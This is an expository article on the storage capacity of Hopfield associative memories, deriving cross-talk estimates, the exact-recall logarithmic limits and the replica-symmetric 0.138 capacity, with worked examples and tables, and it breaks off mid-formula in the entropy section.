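# Predicting memorisation limits in neural networks from Hopfield and spin-glass theory

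## Energy-based memories and the question of how much they can hold

An associative memory retrieves a complete stored item from part of it or a damaged copy. The best-known mathematical model of one is the Hopfield network, which the American physicist John Hopfield published in 1982 and which earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. The network stores each item, or pattern, as a low point of an energy function, and recalls a pattern by moving downhill from the damaged copy to a nearby low point. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing infinite numbers of patterns in a spin-glass model of neural networks*, used the physics of disordered magnets to calculate that a very large network can store at most about 14% as many patterns as it has units. Researchers have since applied the same methods to networks that look quite different from Hopfield's, including language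 models and image generators.

Knowing such a limit in advance would have practical uses. A language model may reproduce passages it has memorised from its training text, including private or copyrighted ones, so a developer would like to know how much text a model of a given size can memorise. Someone who relies on a model for facts may worry instead that its weights may not have room for them all. New training can also overwrite what the weights already store.

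### Hopfield's network

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, built the memory from N simple units, each connected to every other. In the version that later theory uses, unit i has a state sᵢ of either +1 or −1, so the network's state is a list of N signs. A pattern ξ is also a list of N signs. The weight wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between units i and j; it is the same in both directions, and no unit is connected to itself. Hopfield's own units took the values 0 and 1, and he pointed out that the choice of thresholds that makes them equivalent to ±1 units also doubles the information stored at a given accuracy.

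The weights come from a rule that carries the name of the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that connections between nerve cells change when the cells are active together. For p patterns,

wᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢ ξⱼ,

where the sum runs over the patterns. Each pattern in which units i and j have the same sign adds 1/N to their weight, and each pattern in which they differ subtracts 1/N. Nothing here resembles the long training of a modern network. Every pattern goes in once, by addition.

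Recall begins with the units set to the damaged copy. The network then updates one unit at a time, in random order. Each update computes the weighted sum of the other units' states, hᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ sⱼ, and sets unit i to the sign of that sum. If the sum is zero, the unit keeps its state. Recall ends when no update would change any unit's state.

It is not obvious that this ever happens, and the energy function is what proves it. Define

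E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ,

with the sum over all i and j that differ. Every pair appears twice, hence the half. Now update unit k. Only the terms that contain sₖ can change, and because the weights are symmetric those terms add up to −sₖhₖ. The energy therefore changes by −hₖ times the change in sₖ. If the unit flips, it flips towards the sign of hₖ, a change of 2 in that direction, and the energy falls by 2|hₖ|. If it does not flip, the energy stays where it was. There are only 2ᴺ states and the network can never climb back to one it has left, so it must come to rest in a state whose energy no single flip can lower. (Caprioti, Haas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning About Learning*, a teaching paper on the model, print half this energy change. The slip leaves the direction of the change intact, but anyone checking a simulation needs the full value.)

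The argument needs both the symmetry and the one-at-a-time updates. *Hopfield Networks* (Wiskott, 2022) works through a network of two units with weights of −1 in one direction and +1 in the other. One unit always switches to the opposite of the other's state, while the other switches to match, so they never settle. With symmetric weights but simultaneous updates, a network can alternate between two states forever.

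A four-unit example from the textbook chapter *Deterministic Hopfield Networks* shows the whole process, here with one-at-a-time updates and no self-connections. The stored pattern is (+1, −1, −1, +1). The weight is +1/4 between units 1 and 4 and between units 2 and 3, whose signs agree, and −1/4 for the other four pairs. Damage the first entry, so that the network starts at (−1, −1, −1, +1). Three pairs now contribute −1/4 each to the energy and the three pairs that involve unit 1 contribute +1/4 each, for a total of 0. Updating unit 1 gives

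h₁ = (−¼)(−1) + (−¼)(−1) + (¼)(+1) = ¾,

which is positive, so unit 1 switches to +1 and the pattern is whole again. The energy is now −1.5, a fall of 2 × ¾, as it should be. Had unit 2 come up first, its sum would have been −¼ and it would have stayed at −1; units 3 and 4 would have stayed put as well.

If the network starts instead from (−1, +1, −1, −1), with three entries wrong, it ends in (−1, +1, +1, −1), the stored pattern with every sign reversed. The energy depends only on products of two states, so a pattern and its reverse always have the same energy.

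### Overlap, load, basins and spurious states

The overlap m measures how close the network is to a given pattern. It is the average of ξᵢsᵢ over the units, or equivalently 1 minus twice the fraction of wrong entries. The damaged start in the example has m = ½, the restored pattern has m = 1 and the reversed pattern has m = −1. Two unrelated random patterns have an overlap near 0, typically of size 1/√N. The energy is in fact a function of the overlaps alone:

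E = −(N/2)(m₁² + m₂² + … + mₚ²) + p/2.

With one pattern, four units and m = ½, this gives 0, which matches the count above. The formula also shows why the memory works. A state can have low energy only if it has a large overlap with one stored pattern or moderate overlaps with several.

The load of a Hopfield network is α = p/N, where p is the number of patterns and N is the number of units. The patterns contain pN bits and the network has about N²/2 distinct weights, so the network is given about 2α bits to store per weight. Capacity is the largest load at which recall still succeeds by a stated criterion.

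Each stable state has a basin of attraction, the set of starting states from which the network settles there. Hopfield measured basins in simulations with 30 units and 5 random patterns. When the starting state differed from a stored pattern in at most 5 units, the network reached the nearest pattern more than 90% of the time. The rate fell smoothly with distance, to 20% at 12 units, which is twice the rate expected by chance. About 85% of runs from random starting states ended in a stored pattern or its reverse, and another 5% ended very near one. The remaining 10% ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning". These are spurious states, unintended energy minima that the storage rule creates. There are several kinds, and the kind matters for diagnosis.

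The load in that experiment was 5/30, or 17%, which is above the 14% limit for very large networks, yet recall still worked. A network of 30 units is too small to be a good test of a sharp limit. Such discrepancies, called finite-size effects, are a persistent problem when comparing the theory with simulations.

### What a spin glass has to do with it

A spin is an atomic magnet that, in the simplest models, points either up or down. In an ordinary ferromagnet, two interacting spins have lower energy when they point the same way, so the material has two lowest-energy states, all up and all down. The physicist Marc Mézard notes in *Nobel Prize 2024* (Europhysics News, 2024) that it can therefore hold one bit. In a spin glass, such as certain gold-iron alloys, some pairs have lower energy when aligned and others when opposed, in a random mixture.

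Such a mixture usually cannot satisfy all its pairs at once, a condition physicists call frustration. Three units are enough. In an example of Wiskott's, the weights between units 1 and 2 and between units 2 and 3 are positive, but the weight between units 1 and 3 is negative. Every possible state leaves at least one pair unsatisfied, and six of the eight states are stable. Reversing the sign of all three weights removes the frustration and leaves two stable states, one the reverse of the other. In large systems, frustration produces an energy landscape with an enormous number of local minima behind high barriers. Sompolinsky (1988) explains in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Networks* that a cooling spin glass usually gets stuck in one of these minima and never reaches its lowest state.

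A Hopfield network with one stored pattern is equivalent to a ferromagnet. Half the weights may be negative, but the pattern satisfies them all, and relabelling each unit by whether it agrees with the pattern makes every weight positive. With three random patterns, this equivalence begins to fail. The three contributions to a given weight all have the same sign only a quarter of the time, so three quarters of the weights have the wrong sign for one of the patterns. When a network of N units stores a large number p of patterns, each weight is a sum of many random signs and is approximately normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation √p/N. Individually, the weights are then indistinguishable from the couplings of a spin glass. Kinzel (1990), in *Physics of Neural Networks*, identifies the stored patterns as the disorder.

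It is only a resemblance, though. The couplings in a spin glass model are independent of one another, but Hebb's weights are all computed from the same pN signs, and the correlations among them store the memory. The capacity can be thought of as the load at which noise from all the other patterns overwhelms this remaining structure.

The two fields also began with different aims. Caprioti and colleagues observe that spin-glass physicists cared about how many stable states a material had and whether it could reach them, not which states they were. Hopfield introduced a way to choose them. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky adapted the spin-glass mathematics for averaging over random couplings to average over random patterns instead. Their result describes a typical set of patterns in a very large network, so a particular set may behave differently.

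### Two landscapes

The phrase "energy landscape" has two meanings in this literature, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

In the landscape described so far, the weights are fixed and each position is a state of the units, so a network of 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰ positions. The network recalls a memory by moving downhill. A spurious state is a low point that gives a wrong answer.

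The other landscape describes training. Here the data are fixed, a position is a setting of all the weights (4,950 for the same 100 units), and the height is the training error. Learning means moving downhill. A bad low point in this landscape means that training has stalled with some items not stored, although a better setting of the weights may exist. The Hebb rule sets the weights directly, so it involves no movement in this landscape. Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, connect the two landscapes by describing learning as shaping the energy landscape over states and recall as descending it.

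The landscape over weights can be smooth while the landscape over network states is rough. Sompolinsky describes a method, due to the physicist Elizabeth Gardner and her coworkers, that treats the weights as variables and adds a penalty for every violation of the requirement that the patterns be stable. For reasonable choices of penalty, every local minimum in the landscape over weights is also a global minimum, so simply moving downhill finds a solution if one exists. The resulting network can still have spurious states. Spin-glass theory can help in studying both landscapes, but a theorem about one is not evidence about the other.

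The distinction also matters when applying Hopfield's limit to a present-day language model. Such a model has a training landscape but does not appear to have a landscape over states, because a standard transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers and stops, without settling into a low point. Anyone who applies the limit to such a model first has to explain what replaces recall by descent.

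### How to judge a capacity prediction

A prediction of capacity has several parts, and some can be wrong while others are right. The most robust part is usually the growth law, which describes how capacity rises with network size. In the Hopfield model, capacity is proportional to the number of units, N. Doubling N quadruples the number of weights, and the network then holds twice as many patterns, each twice as long. Hopfield checked this scaling by comparing networks of 30 and 100 units. A correct growth law is useful even if the rest of the prediction is wrong, because one can measure the capacity of a small network and extrapolate to larger ones.

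The constant in front of N predicts nothing until one specifies what counts as recall. Hopfield's estimate was about 0.15N and the later calculation gave about 0.14N, but without that criterion the closeness of the two figures may overstate their agreement. In the simulations with 100 units and 15 patterns, about half the patterns led to stable states with fewer than 5 wrong units, and the rest drifted to states quite different from where they began. Fifteen patterns would therefore exceed capacity for a user who needs every pattern back exactly, but might be within it for one who can tolerate a few errors in half of them.

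Networks with similar theoretical capacities can behave very differently when overfilled, and for many purposes how a network fails matters more than its exact capacity. In the standard model, adding patterns beyond capacity makes all the patterns irretrievable, old and new, and in the large-network theory the share of wrong bits jumps to one half. Hopfield also considered a small change to the rule, in which weights are limited to whole numbers from −3 to 3 and any increment beyond that range is lost. That network keeps its recent patterns, with slightly more noise, and loses the old ones.

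The hardest test of a result for random data is whether it carries over to real data. Nearly all the calculations assume patterns made of independent coin flips. Hopfield defended this assumption by arguing that signals preprocessed for efficient storage would look random. In the same paper, he stored seven random patterns and an eighth that resembled one of them in a network of 100 units, where two random patterns differ in about 50 places. When the two similar patterns differed in 30 places, both were usually stable. At 20 places, their low points were usually still distinct but had shifted, and at 10 they had often merged into one.

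Random patterns fall between the best and worst cases for storage. Patterns with exactly zero overlap produce no mutual noise in a large network, and the Hebb rule stores them better than random ones. Whether correlation raises or lowers capacity depends on the learning rule, and Kinzel reports that correlated patterns raise the maximum capacity when the weights are the best possible. *Deterministic Hopfield Networks* acknowledges that realistic patterns are not random but says the random-pattern formula should still describe typical errors in large networks. The chapter does not derive this claim, and only measurement can show whether it holds for text, which contains near-duplicates and stock phrases.

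## A first estimate from cross-talk, and the choice of what counts as recall

The full derivation of the 14% limit requires advanced mathematics, but elementary probability gives a rough estimate. We start the network exactly in one of its stored patterns and calculate the probability that a given unit flips at its first update. We test an intact pattern first because a network that cannot keep one stable is unlikely to restore a damaged one.

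### Signal and noise at a single unit

Call the pattern in question ξ and any other stored pattern η. With Hebb's weights, the input to unit i is

hᵢ = ((N − 1)/N) ξᵢ + (1/N) Σ ηᵢ ηⱼ ξⱼ,

where the sum runs over the other p − 1 patterns and the other N − 1 units. The part in front of the sum comes from ξ itself and always has the correct sign. The sum is the cross-talk, the noise that all the other stored patterns add. Multiplying by ξᵢ makes a positive result mean "stay" and a negative one mean "flip":

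ξᵢhᵢ ≈ 1 + (1/N) Σ ξᵢ ηᵢ ηⱼ ξⱼ.

If the patterns are random, every term in the sum is a product of four random signs, so it is +1 or −1 with equal odds. The terms are also independent, because each contains an entry ηⱼ that occurs in no other term. The cross-talk at one unit therefore behaves like a sum of (p − 1)(N − 1) coin flips, as *Long Sequence Hopfield Memory* (2023) notes in its review of the classical calculation. This sum has mean zero and variance equal to the number of flips. Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², so the resulting variance is about p/N.

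So the signal is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of √(p/N), the square root of the load α. With many terms the noise is close to Gaussian, and the unit flips when the noise falls below −1. The chance of that is

P = ½ erfc(√(N/2p)),

where erfc is the complementary error function. In other words, P is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds √(N/p). For 100 patterns in 1000 units the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, so a flip needs a fluctuation of 3.2 standard deviations, and P is about 0.08%. On average, fewer than one of the 1000 units would flip.

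The same estimate applies when the network starts from a damaged copy of a pattern. If the starting overlap is m, the signal falls from 1 to m while the noise stays the same size. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) shows a run with 18 patterns in 400 units in which 28% of the entries start out wrong, so m = 0.44. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.21. If all units updated at once, about 2% would be wrong afterwards, and the signal for the next round would be 0.96. Dehghani's run updates one unit at a time, and the network recovers the pattern completely.

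### Why exact recall costs a logarithm

P depends only on the ratio p/N. So if a small, fixed share of wrong units is acceptable, the network can store a number of patterns proportional to N. But exact recall requires all N units to be correct at once, and a larger network has more units that can be wrong.

What matters then is the worst noise among the N units. The largest of N independent standard normal variables is about √(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. For 1000 units that is 3.7. The worst noise in the pattern is thus about √(p/N) × √(2 ln N), and it stays below the signal of 1 only if

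p < N/(2 ln N).

If every stored pattern must be recalled exactly, the worst noise is the largest of Np values. Since p is nearly proportional to N, ln(Np) is roughly 2 ln N, and the limit halves to N/(4 ln N).

In *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory*, McEliece, Posner and colleagues (1987) used techniques from coding theory to show that the limit is N/(2 ln N) patterns if most of them must be exactly recoverable, and N/(4 ln N) if all of them must be.

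The Gaussian approximation could be a problem here because these limits depend on events four or five standard deviations out, where it is least reliable. The proof that Löwe (1996) sketches in *On the storage capacity of the Hopfield model* avoids the approximation. It uses a standard inequality for sums of coin flips to bound the chance that a given unit flips by e^(−N/2p). The chance that any of the N units flips is then at most N times that, whether or not the units are independent. This proves that patterns are stable when their number is below the limit. Proving that the limit cannot be raised takes a separate argument, and Löwe and Vermet (2015), in *Capacity of an associative memory model on random graph architectures*, credit earlier work with showing that the constant ½ is optimal.

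For N = 1000, the two criteria that require exact recall give capacities of about 72 and 36 patterns. The replica calculation, which allows a few wrong units, gives about 138.

| Patterns in 1000 units | Standard deviation of cross-talk | Chance that a unit flips | Expected flips per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.19 | 7 in 100 million | 0.00007 |
| 72 | 0.27 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| 138 | 0.37 | 0.36% | 3.6 |

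With 72 stored patterns, about nine in ten are perfectly stable. With 36, the chance that any of the 36,000 stored entries is unstable is about 1 in 400. Both results are better than the criteria require because the logarithmic formulas, which hold for very large N, leave out a factor of √(p/2πN) in front of the exponential and so underestimate capacity at this size. If we use the full expression for P and treat the flips as independent, half the patterns are intact when about 98 are stored, and there is an even chance that all are intact when about 56 are stored. For a network of realistic size, it is better to compute P than to rely on the formulas.

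Because of the logarithm, the number of patterns a network can recall exactly grows more slowly than N. If someone measures exact recall in a network of 100 units and extrapolates in proportion to N, the estimate for a million units will be about three times too high, since ln 1,000,000 is three times ln 100.

### Different questions with similar answers

Small changes in the wording of a criterion can change the constant, though different wordings sometimes give the same one. Löwe lists a stricter version of the requirement that all patterns be stable. It requires that, with certainty, only finitely many networks fail in a sequence of ever larger ones. The sufficient condition then becomes N/(6 ln N), or 24 patterns for 1000 units. *Accuracy and capacity of Modern Hopfield networks with synaptic noise* (2025) describes a common convention in which capacity is the load at which a single pattern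 has a 1/N chance of imperfect recall. Setting N × P equal to 1/N gives N/(4 ln N) to leading order, which is the same formula as for exact recall of all patterns, although the definition concerns only one.

Published derivations need checking for the same reason. Kleinfeld's (2005) lecture notes, *Storage Capacity in Associative Networks for (Near) Perfect Recall*, reach N/(4 ln N) through two mistakes that cancel. They require the probability of any error anywhere to stay below 1/(Np), which should give N/(8 ln N), and then drop a ln p term that is nearly as large as ln N.

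All of these conditions assume that patterns start undamaged. If a fraction r of the entries starts out wrong, the signal in the first round is 1 − 2r, and Löwe shows that the earlier limits are multiplied by (1 − 2r)² when the network must repair the damage in a single step. With 10% damage, the limit falls from 72 patterns to 46. Löwe and Vermet report a proof by David Burshtein that randomly damaged inputs do not lower the exact capacity if the network can take several steps, and for very large networks the damage can approach half the entries.

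Random errors are easier to correct, however, than errors chosen by an adversary, which Komlos and Paturi (1988) studied in *Convergence Results in an Associative Memory Model*. They proved that with fewer than N/(4 ln N) patterns, the network corrects every set of errors covering up to 2.4% of the units. The true limit may be higher, but it cannot come near half the units, even with very few patterns. Simulations do not help much here, because they sample random errors and would almost never include the worst ones.

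### The disagreement of 1985

The difference between exact and approximate recall was not obvious at first. Hopfield had concluded from simulations and a version of the noise estimate that capacity grows in proportion to N, with a constant between 0.1 and 0.2. The physicist Gérard Weisbuch and the information theorist Edward Posner had separately found that the stored patterns are stable only below N/(2 ln N). These claims look incompatible, because N/(2 ln N) is less than 0.1N, the low end of Hopfield's range, once N passes about 150.

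Weisbuch and Fogelman-Soulié (1985), in *Scaling laws for the attractors of Hopfield networks*, traced the difference to Hopfield's choice to hold the probability that one unit is stable fixed as the network grew, which makes the number of patterns proportional to N. But a pattern of N entries is stable only if all N units are stable. Weisbuch and Fogelman-Soulié multiplied the probabilities for every unit of every pattern, as though they were independent, and obtained a capacity that grows as N/ln N. They tested this in networks of 50 to 500 units, adjusting the number of patterns until there was an even chance that every entry was stable. The simulated capacities followed the predicted curve and lay slightly above it. Numerical tests in *Associative Memory for Quantum Entangled States* (2026) also agreed with N/ln N for the classical network.

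The estimate had erred in the same direction in Hopfield's own check. For 10 patterns in 100 units, it gave a 0.91% chance of error per unit, which implied that about 40% of the patterns would be error-free, but the simulation found 60%. A likely reason is that all the units of one pattern share the same overlaps with the other patterns, so errors cluster in some patterns and leave more of the others error-free than independent errors would.

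Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky resolved the conflict in *Storing infinite numbers of patterns in a spin-glass model of neural networks*. They found that at small loads the expected number of wrong units in a recalled pattern is

N √(α/2π) e^(−1/2α).

The wrong units are a tiny share of N for any small α, but their average number vanishes for large N only if α is below 1/(2 ln N), which is Weisbuch and Posner's condition. At a load of α = 0.1, a network of 1000 units has on average about one wrong unit per pattern. A network of a million units has about 800, so almost no pattern is reproduced exactly, yet each is more than 99.9% correct. Hopfield would count that as success and Weisbuch as failure, but they differ only in how they define recall.

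The match between Hopfield's 0.15 and the later 0.14 is partly due to small networks and a lenient standard of recall. Hopfield's simulations used 0/1 units without the thresholds that double their storage. Half the units are silent in a typical pattern, which halves the signal but reduces the standard deviation of the noise only by a factor of √2. A load of 0.15 therefore gives the same signal-to-noise ratio as a load of 0.30 in ±1 units, which is more than twice the theoretical limit. Weisbuch and Fogelman-Soulié mention that simulations by Pierre Peretto with about 500 units had given less optimistic results than Hopfield's.

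Even if a few wrong units are allowed, successful recall can be defined in more than one way. Charles Newman required an energy barrier around each pattern, meaning that every state at some fixed distance from the pattern must have a higher energy than the pattern itself, by an amount proportional to N. Löwe reports that Newman proved such barriers exist at a load of 0.056, and that later proofs raised this to 0.071 and then 0.08. *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns* (Stojnic, 2026) reports newer estimates that put the limit for this criterion near 0.13. This limit is below 0.138 because the criterion requires more than a stable state close to the pattern.

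### Where the one-step estimate fails

The chance of a flip, P, rises smoothly with load, from 0.08% at a load of 0.1 to 0.36% at 0.138 and 1.3% at 0.2, with no sign of a breakdown at 0.138. If 1% of wrong units were acceptable, the formula would give a capacity of 0.185N, which is well into the range where a large network retrieves nothing.

The trouble is that P describes only the first update, with every other unit still correct. As *Deterministic Hopfield Networks* points out, each error tends to make later ones more likely, so P is only a lower bound on the error rate in the long run. (For exact recall this does not matter. A pattern is stable if no unit would flip from it, and one step decides that.)

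The obvious repair is to account for the lost signal. At a load of 0.138, flipping 0.36% of the units reduces the overlap from 1 to 0.993, and one can put that weaker signal back into the estimate and repeat. If the noise keeps its original strength, the overlap settles where

m = erf(m/√(2α)),

with erf = 1 − erfc. This hardly changes the answer. The share of wrong units rises from 0.36% to 0.38% and stops there. The equation has a solution with m above zero for every load up to 2/π, or about 0.64, so the loss of signal cannot explain a collapse at 0.138.

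The noise must therefore grow, as the energy function confirms. Every flip lowers the energy, so it must raise the sum of the squared overlaps with all the stored patterns. A flip away from the pattern being recalled reduces that pattern's squared overlap, so the sum of the other squared overlaps, which is the variance of the cross-talk, must grow by more than this loss. The units that go wrong are the ones that the other patterns were pushing hardest, and once flipped they add to the push on all the other units.

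When 0.36% of the units have flipped, the squared overlap with the correct pattern has fallen by 0.014, so the variance of the noise has risen from 0.138 to at least 0.152. With that noise, the same Gaussian formula gives about 0.55% wrong units, which raises the noise again. At a load of 0.05 this feedback is negligible because only about four units in a million flip at the start, so the one-step estimate and the formula of Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky agree at small loads. Near the limit they differ. Stojnic's survey gives an error rate of 0.4% for the 0.14 capacity, which is close to the one-step figure, whereas the replica calculation, which solves for the errors and the noise together, gives about 1.5%.

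## The replica calculation of the 0.138 limit

In *Storing infinite numbers of patterns in a spin-glass model of neural networks*, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky solved for the errors and the noise together. They looked for the states in which a very large network can remain, rather than following the network update by update, and calculated how closely those states resemble a stored pattern.

### Why the average is hard to take

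The calculation starts from a noisy version of the network. At temperature T, unit i takes the value +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2hᵢ/T)). At T = 0 this is the original rule, and at very high temperatures each unit is close to a coin flip. Over a long run, the network visits each state with a probability proportional to e^(−βE), where β = 1/T. The sum of these weights over all 2ᴺ states,

Z = Σ e^(−βE),

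is the partition function, and f = −ln Z/(βN) is the free energy per unit. At low temperatures the states of lowest energy dominate the sum, and f approaches the lowest energy per unit. One can also work out the free energy of only those states that have a given overlap m with a pattern. If it has a minimum near m = 1, a large network that starts close to the pattern stays close to it.

Z depends on the patterns, and the answer should hold for a typical set of them. The calculation therefore averages ln Z over pattern sets, because (ln Z)/N hardly varies from one set to another. Barra and Durante (2026) proved in *Existence of the thermodynamic limit for the Hopfield model* that the probability of (ln Z)/N deviating from its average by any fixed amount shrinks exponentially as N grows. Z itself varies enormously. Suppose that Z is e⁵⁰ for almost every set of patterns but e¹⁰⁰ for one set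 in a million. The average of ln Z is still about 50, but the average of Z is about e⁸⁶, which describes none of the sets. For patterns with normally distributed entries in place of ±1, Camilli, Contucci and Mingione (2026) note in *The solution of the Hopfield model with Gaussian patterns* that averaging Z gives an infinite answer at every temperature of 1 or below.

Z is much easier to average than ln Z. Z is a sum of terms e^(−βE), so its average is the sum of their averages. Each term is a product with one factor per pattern, and because the patterns are independent, each factor can be averaged separately. The logarithm of the sum does not split up in this way.

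### The replica trick

The way round the logarithm is an identity:

ln Z = lim (Zⁿ − 1)/n as n → 0.

With Z = 5 and n = 0.001, for instance, the right-hand side is 1.611, while ln 5 is 1.609.

When n is a whole number, Zⁿ is the partition function of n copies of the network, called replicas, which store the same patterns and do not interact. Averaging over the patterns ties the copies together. Take a pattern that none of the replicas is recalling. Its overlap with each replica is a sum of N random signs divided by N, so it is nearly Gaussian with variance 1/N. Its overlaps with two replicas a and b are correlated, because the same pattern enters both, and the correlation equals the agreement between the two replicas' states,

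q(a,b) = (1/N) Σ sᵢᵃ sᵢᵇ.

The energy contains only squares of overlaps, so averaging over this pattern is a standard Gaussian integral, which gives det(1 − βQ)^(−1/2), where Q is the n × n matrix of agreements. Each of the other patterns that no replica is recalling contributes the same factor. The averaged formula therefore contains Q but none of these individual patterns.

For large N, a single choice of Q and m dominates the sum over states. The next steps, finding that choice and letting n shrink to zero, are not rigorous. The formula holds for whole numbers of replicas, but there is no guarantee that it continues correctly to zero. One also has to guess the form of Q, because a matrix with zero rows gives no indication of it. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky made the simplest guess, replica symmetry, in which every two replicas agree to the same degree q. Bovier and Gayrard (1997), in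 *Hopfield models as generalized random mean field models*, objected that such methods involve "mathematically unjustified procedures" and do little to explain why the model behaves as it does.

### Three numbers that describe a state

Replica symmetry reduces the description of a state to three numbers, called order parameters. The first is the overlap m with the pattern being recalled, introduced earlier. The second is the freezing parameter q, the average, over units, of the square of each unit's mean state. It is 0 if every unit spends equal time at +1 and −1, and 1 if no unit ever changes.

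The third number, r, measures the noise from all the other patterns. It is the sum of the squared overlaps with those patterns, divided by the load α = p/N. In a state unrelated to those patterns, each of the roughly αN squared overlaps averages 1/N, so r = 1. In general the cross-talk has variance αr, and the one-step estimate amounts to setting r = 1.

If z is a standard normal variable and ⟨ ⟩ is an average over it, the three numbers must satisfy

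m = ⟨tanh β(m + √(αr) z)⟩,

q = ⟨tanh² β(m + √(αr) z)⟩,

r = q/[1 − β(1 − q)]².

All the equations except the third describe the same signal and noise as the earlier estimate. Each unit receives a signal m and Gaussian noise of standard deviation √(αr), and a unit with input h has mean state tanh βh.

At zero temperature the tanh becomes a sign, and the first equation becomes m = erf(m/√(2αr)). Every unit freezes, so q = 1, but the product β(1 − q) approaches a finite value, C. The equations are then

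C = √(2/(παr)) e^(−m²/(2αr)) and r = 1/(1 − C)².

C is twice the probability density of inputs at zero, so it measures how many units are close to flipping. If the network's state overlaps slightly with a pattern it is not recalling, the overlap shifts the input to every unit, and the units that flip in response increase the overlap by a fraction C. That increase flips more units, which adds C², and so on. The total is 1 + C + C² + … = 1/(1 − C), so the standard deviation of the noise grows by this factor. The one-step estimate leaves out this feedback.

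### One equation for the limit

The zero-temperature equations reduce to one. Let y = m/√(2αr), which is the signal-to-noise ratio divided by √2. The first equation becomes m = erf(y). The equation for r, written as √r(1 − C) = 1, becomes

√r = 1 + √(2/(πα)) e^(−y²).

Multiplying both sides by √(2α) turns the left side into √(2αr), which is m/y, or erf(y)/y. Therefore

y(√(2α) + (2/√π) e^(−y²)) = erf(y).

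There is no need for an equation solver, because the load can go on one side by itself:

α = ½ [erf(y)/y − (2/√π) e^(−y²)]².

Choosing a value of y gives the load at which that value is a solution.

| y | Overlap m = erf(y) | Load α |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.520 | 0.013 |
| 1.0 | 0.843 | 0.091 |
| 1.5 | 0.966 | 0.138 |
| 2.0 | 0.995 | 0.114 |
| 2.5 | 0.9996 | 0.079 |
| 3.0 | 0.99998 | 0.056 |

As y increases, the load rises to a maximum of 0.1379 at y = 1.51, where m = 0.967, and then falls. No larger load has a solution with m above zero, so the capacity is 0.138. Numerical work on the original equations can miss the exact end point. For example, Dehghani followed the retrieval solution as the load increased and lost it at about 0.1376.

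At the limit, 1.6% of the units in a recalled pattern are wrong (the 1985 paper has 1.5%), or about 16 in a network of 1000. C is 0.18, so the feedback increases the standard deviation of the noise by 22%, from 0.37 to 0.45.

### Why recall fails all at once

Every load below the maximum appears twice in the table's curve, once on each side of the peak, so there are two solutions with m above zero. The one with the larger m is stable and describes recall. The other is unstable, so any small change in m grows.

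| Load | Wrong units, one-step estimate | Wrong units, replica result | Noise (standard deviation), replica result | Overlap of the unstable solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0004% | 0.0004% | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| 0.10 | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| 0.13 | 0.28% | 0.64% | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| 0.138 | 0.36% | 1.6% | 0.45 | 0.97 |

As the load increases, the stable overlap falls and the unstable one rises until they meet. Physicists call such a meeting point a spinodal, and *Phases in a class of associative memories via hidden neurons* (2026) identifies the Hopfield limit as one. Recall is 98% accurate just below the limit, then drops abruptly because the only solution left above it is m = 0, at which half the units are wrong.

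Repeated substitution starts from m = 1 and r = 1 and recalculates both in each round. At a load of 0.13, below the limit, the overlap m settles at 0.987. At 0.15, above the limit, the first four rounds give 0.990, 0.983, 0.976 and 0.970, and the overlap then keeps falling to zero.

Someone monitoring a memory's error rate for signs of trouble could miss the approaching collapse. At a load of 0.10, almost three quarters of the limit, only one unit in a thousand is wrong. At 0.13, the error rate is six times higher but still below 1%. A 2% error threshold would therefore give no warning before the collapse.

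The unstable solution does not mark the edge of the basin of attraction. At a load of 0.045 its overlap is 0.71, but in Dehghani's run at that load the network recovered from an overlap of 0.44. Random damage is unrelated to the other stored patterns, so a freshly damaged copy starts with r close to 1. In the unstable solution, the errors are already correlated with the other patterns, and the noise is much stronger.

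### The lowest states, and the effect of temperature

The equations also have a solution with m = 0 at every load. This is the spin-glass state, in which √r = 1 + √(2/(πα)). The network is frozen but has no appreciable overlap with any pattern. Its overlaps with all the patterns are small but larger than in a random state, typically by a factor of about three at a load of 0.138.

To compare the two kinds of state, divide the energy by N and write it in terms of the order parameters:

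E/N = ½α(1 − r) − ½m².

At low load, a retrieval state has m and r close to 1, so its energy is very close to −½ per unit. The spin-glass state has energy −1/π − √(2α/π), which falls to −½ at a load of 0.052 (Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky give 0.051). The retrieval states have the lowest energy only below that load. At a load of 0.138, the spin-glass state has energy −0.61 and the retrieval states −0.50.

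Between these two loads the retrieval states are metastable: states of lower energy exist, but a barrier blocks the way to them. The barrier's height is proportional to N, so a large network that starts near a pattern stays there for practical purposes. Recall therefore works as well at a load of 0.06 as at 0.04. The difference matters only for other uses of the network, such as a search for the state of lowest energy, which would find a stored pattern at 0.04 and a meaningless state at 0.06.

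At positive temperatures, as Dehghani explains, m and q together identify the phase. Both are zero in the paramagnetic phase, where the units flip too freely to hold any state. In the spin-glass phase q is positive and m is zero, and in the retrieval phase both are nonzero. As the temperature falls, the spin-glass phase begins at T = 1 + √α, which is 1.32 at a load of 0.1, and q rises smoothly from zero. *The dimensionality of the Hopfield model* (2026) classifies the other two boundaries, where retrieval states first appear and where they become the lowest states, as first-order transitions, in which the order parameters jump.

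Temperature and load both act as noise, so the network tolerates less of one when there is more of the other. With very few patterns, the overlap satisfies m = tanh(m/T), which gives 0.96 at T = 0.5 and falls to zero at T = 1. As the load grows, the highest temperature at which recall works falls from 1 to zero at a load of about 0.138. The temperature below which retrieval states have the lowest free energy also starts at 1 but reaches zero at a load of 0.051. Some noise can still be useful because it removes mixture states before it removes retrieval states.

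### A negative entropy

The solution contains an impossibility, which its authors pointed out themselves. At zero temperature, the entropy per unit is the logarithm of the number of lowest states, divided by N. There is always at least one such state, so the entropy cannot be negative. The replica-symmetric formula,

S = −½α[ln(1 − C) + C/(1 − C)],

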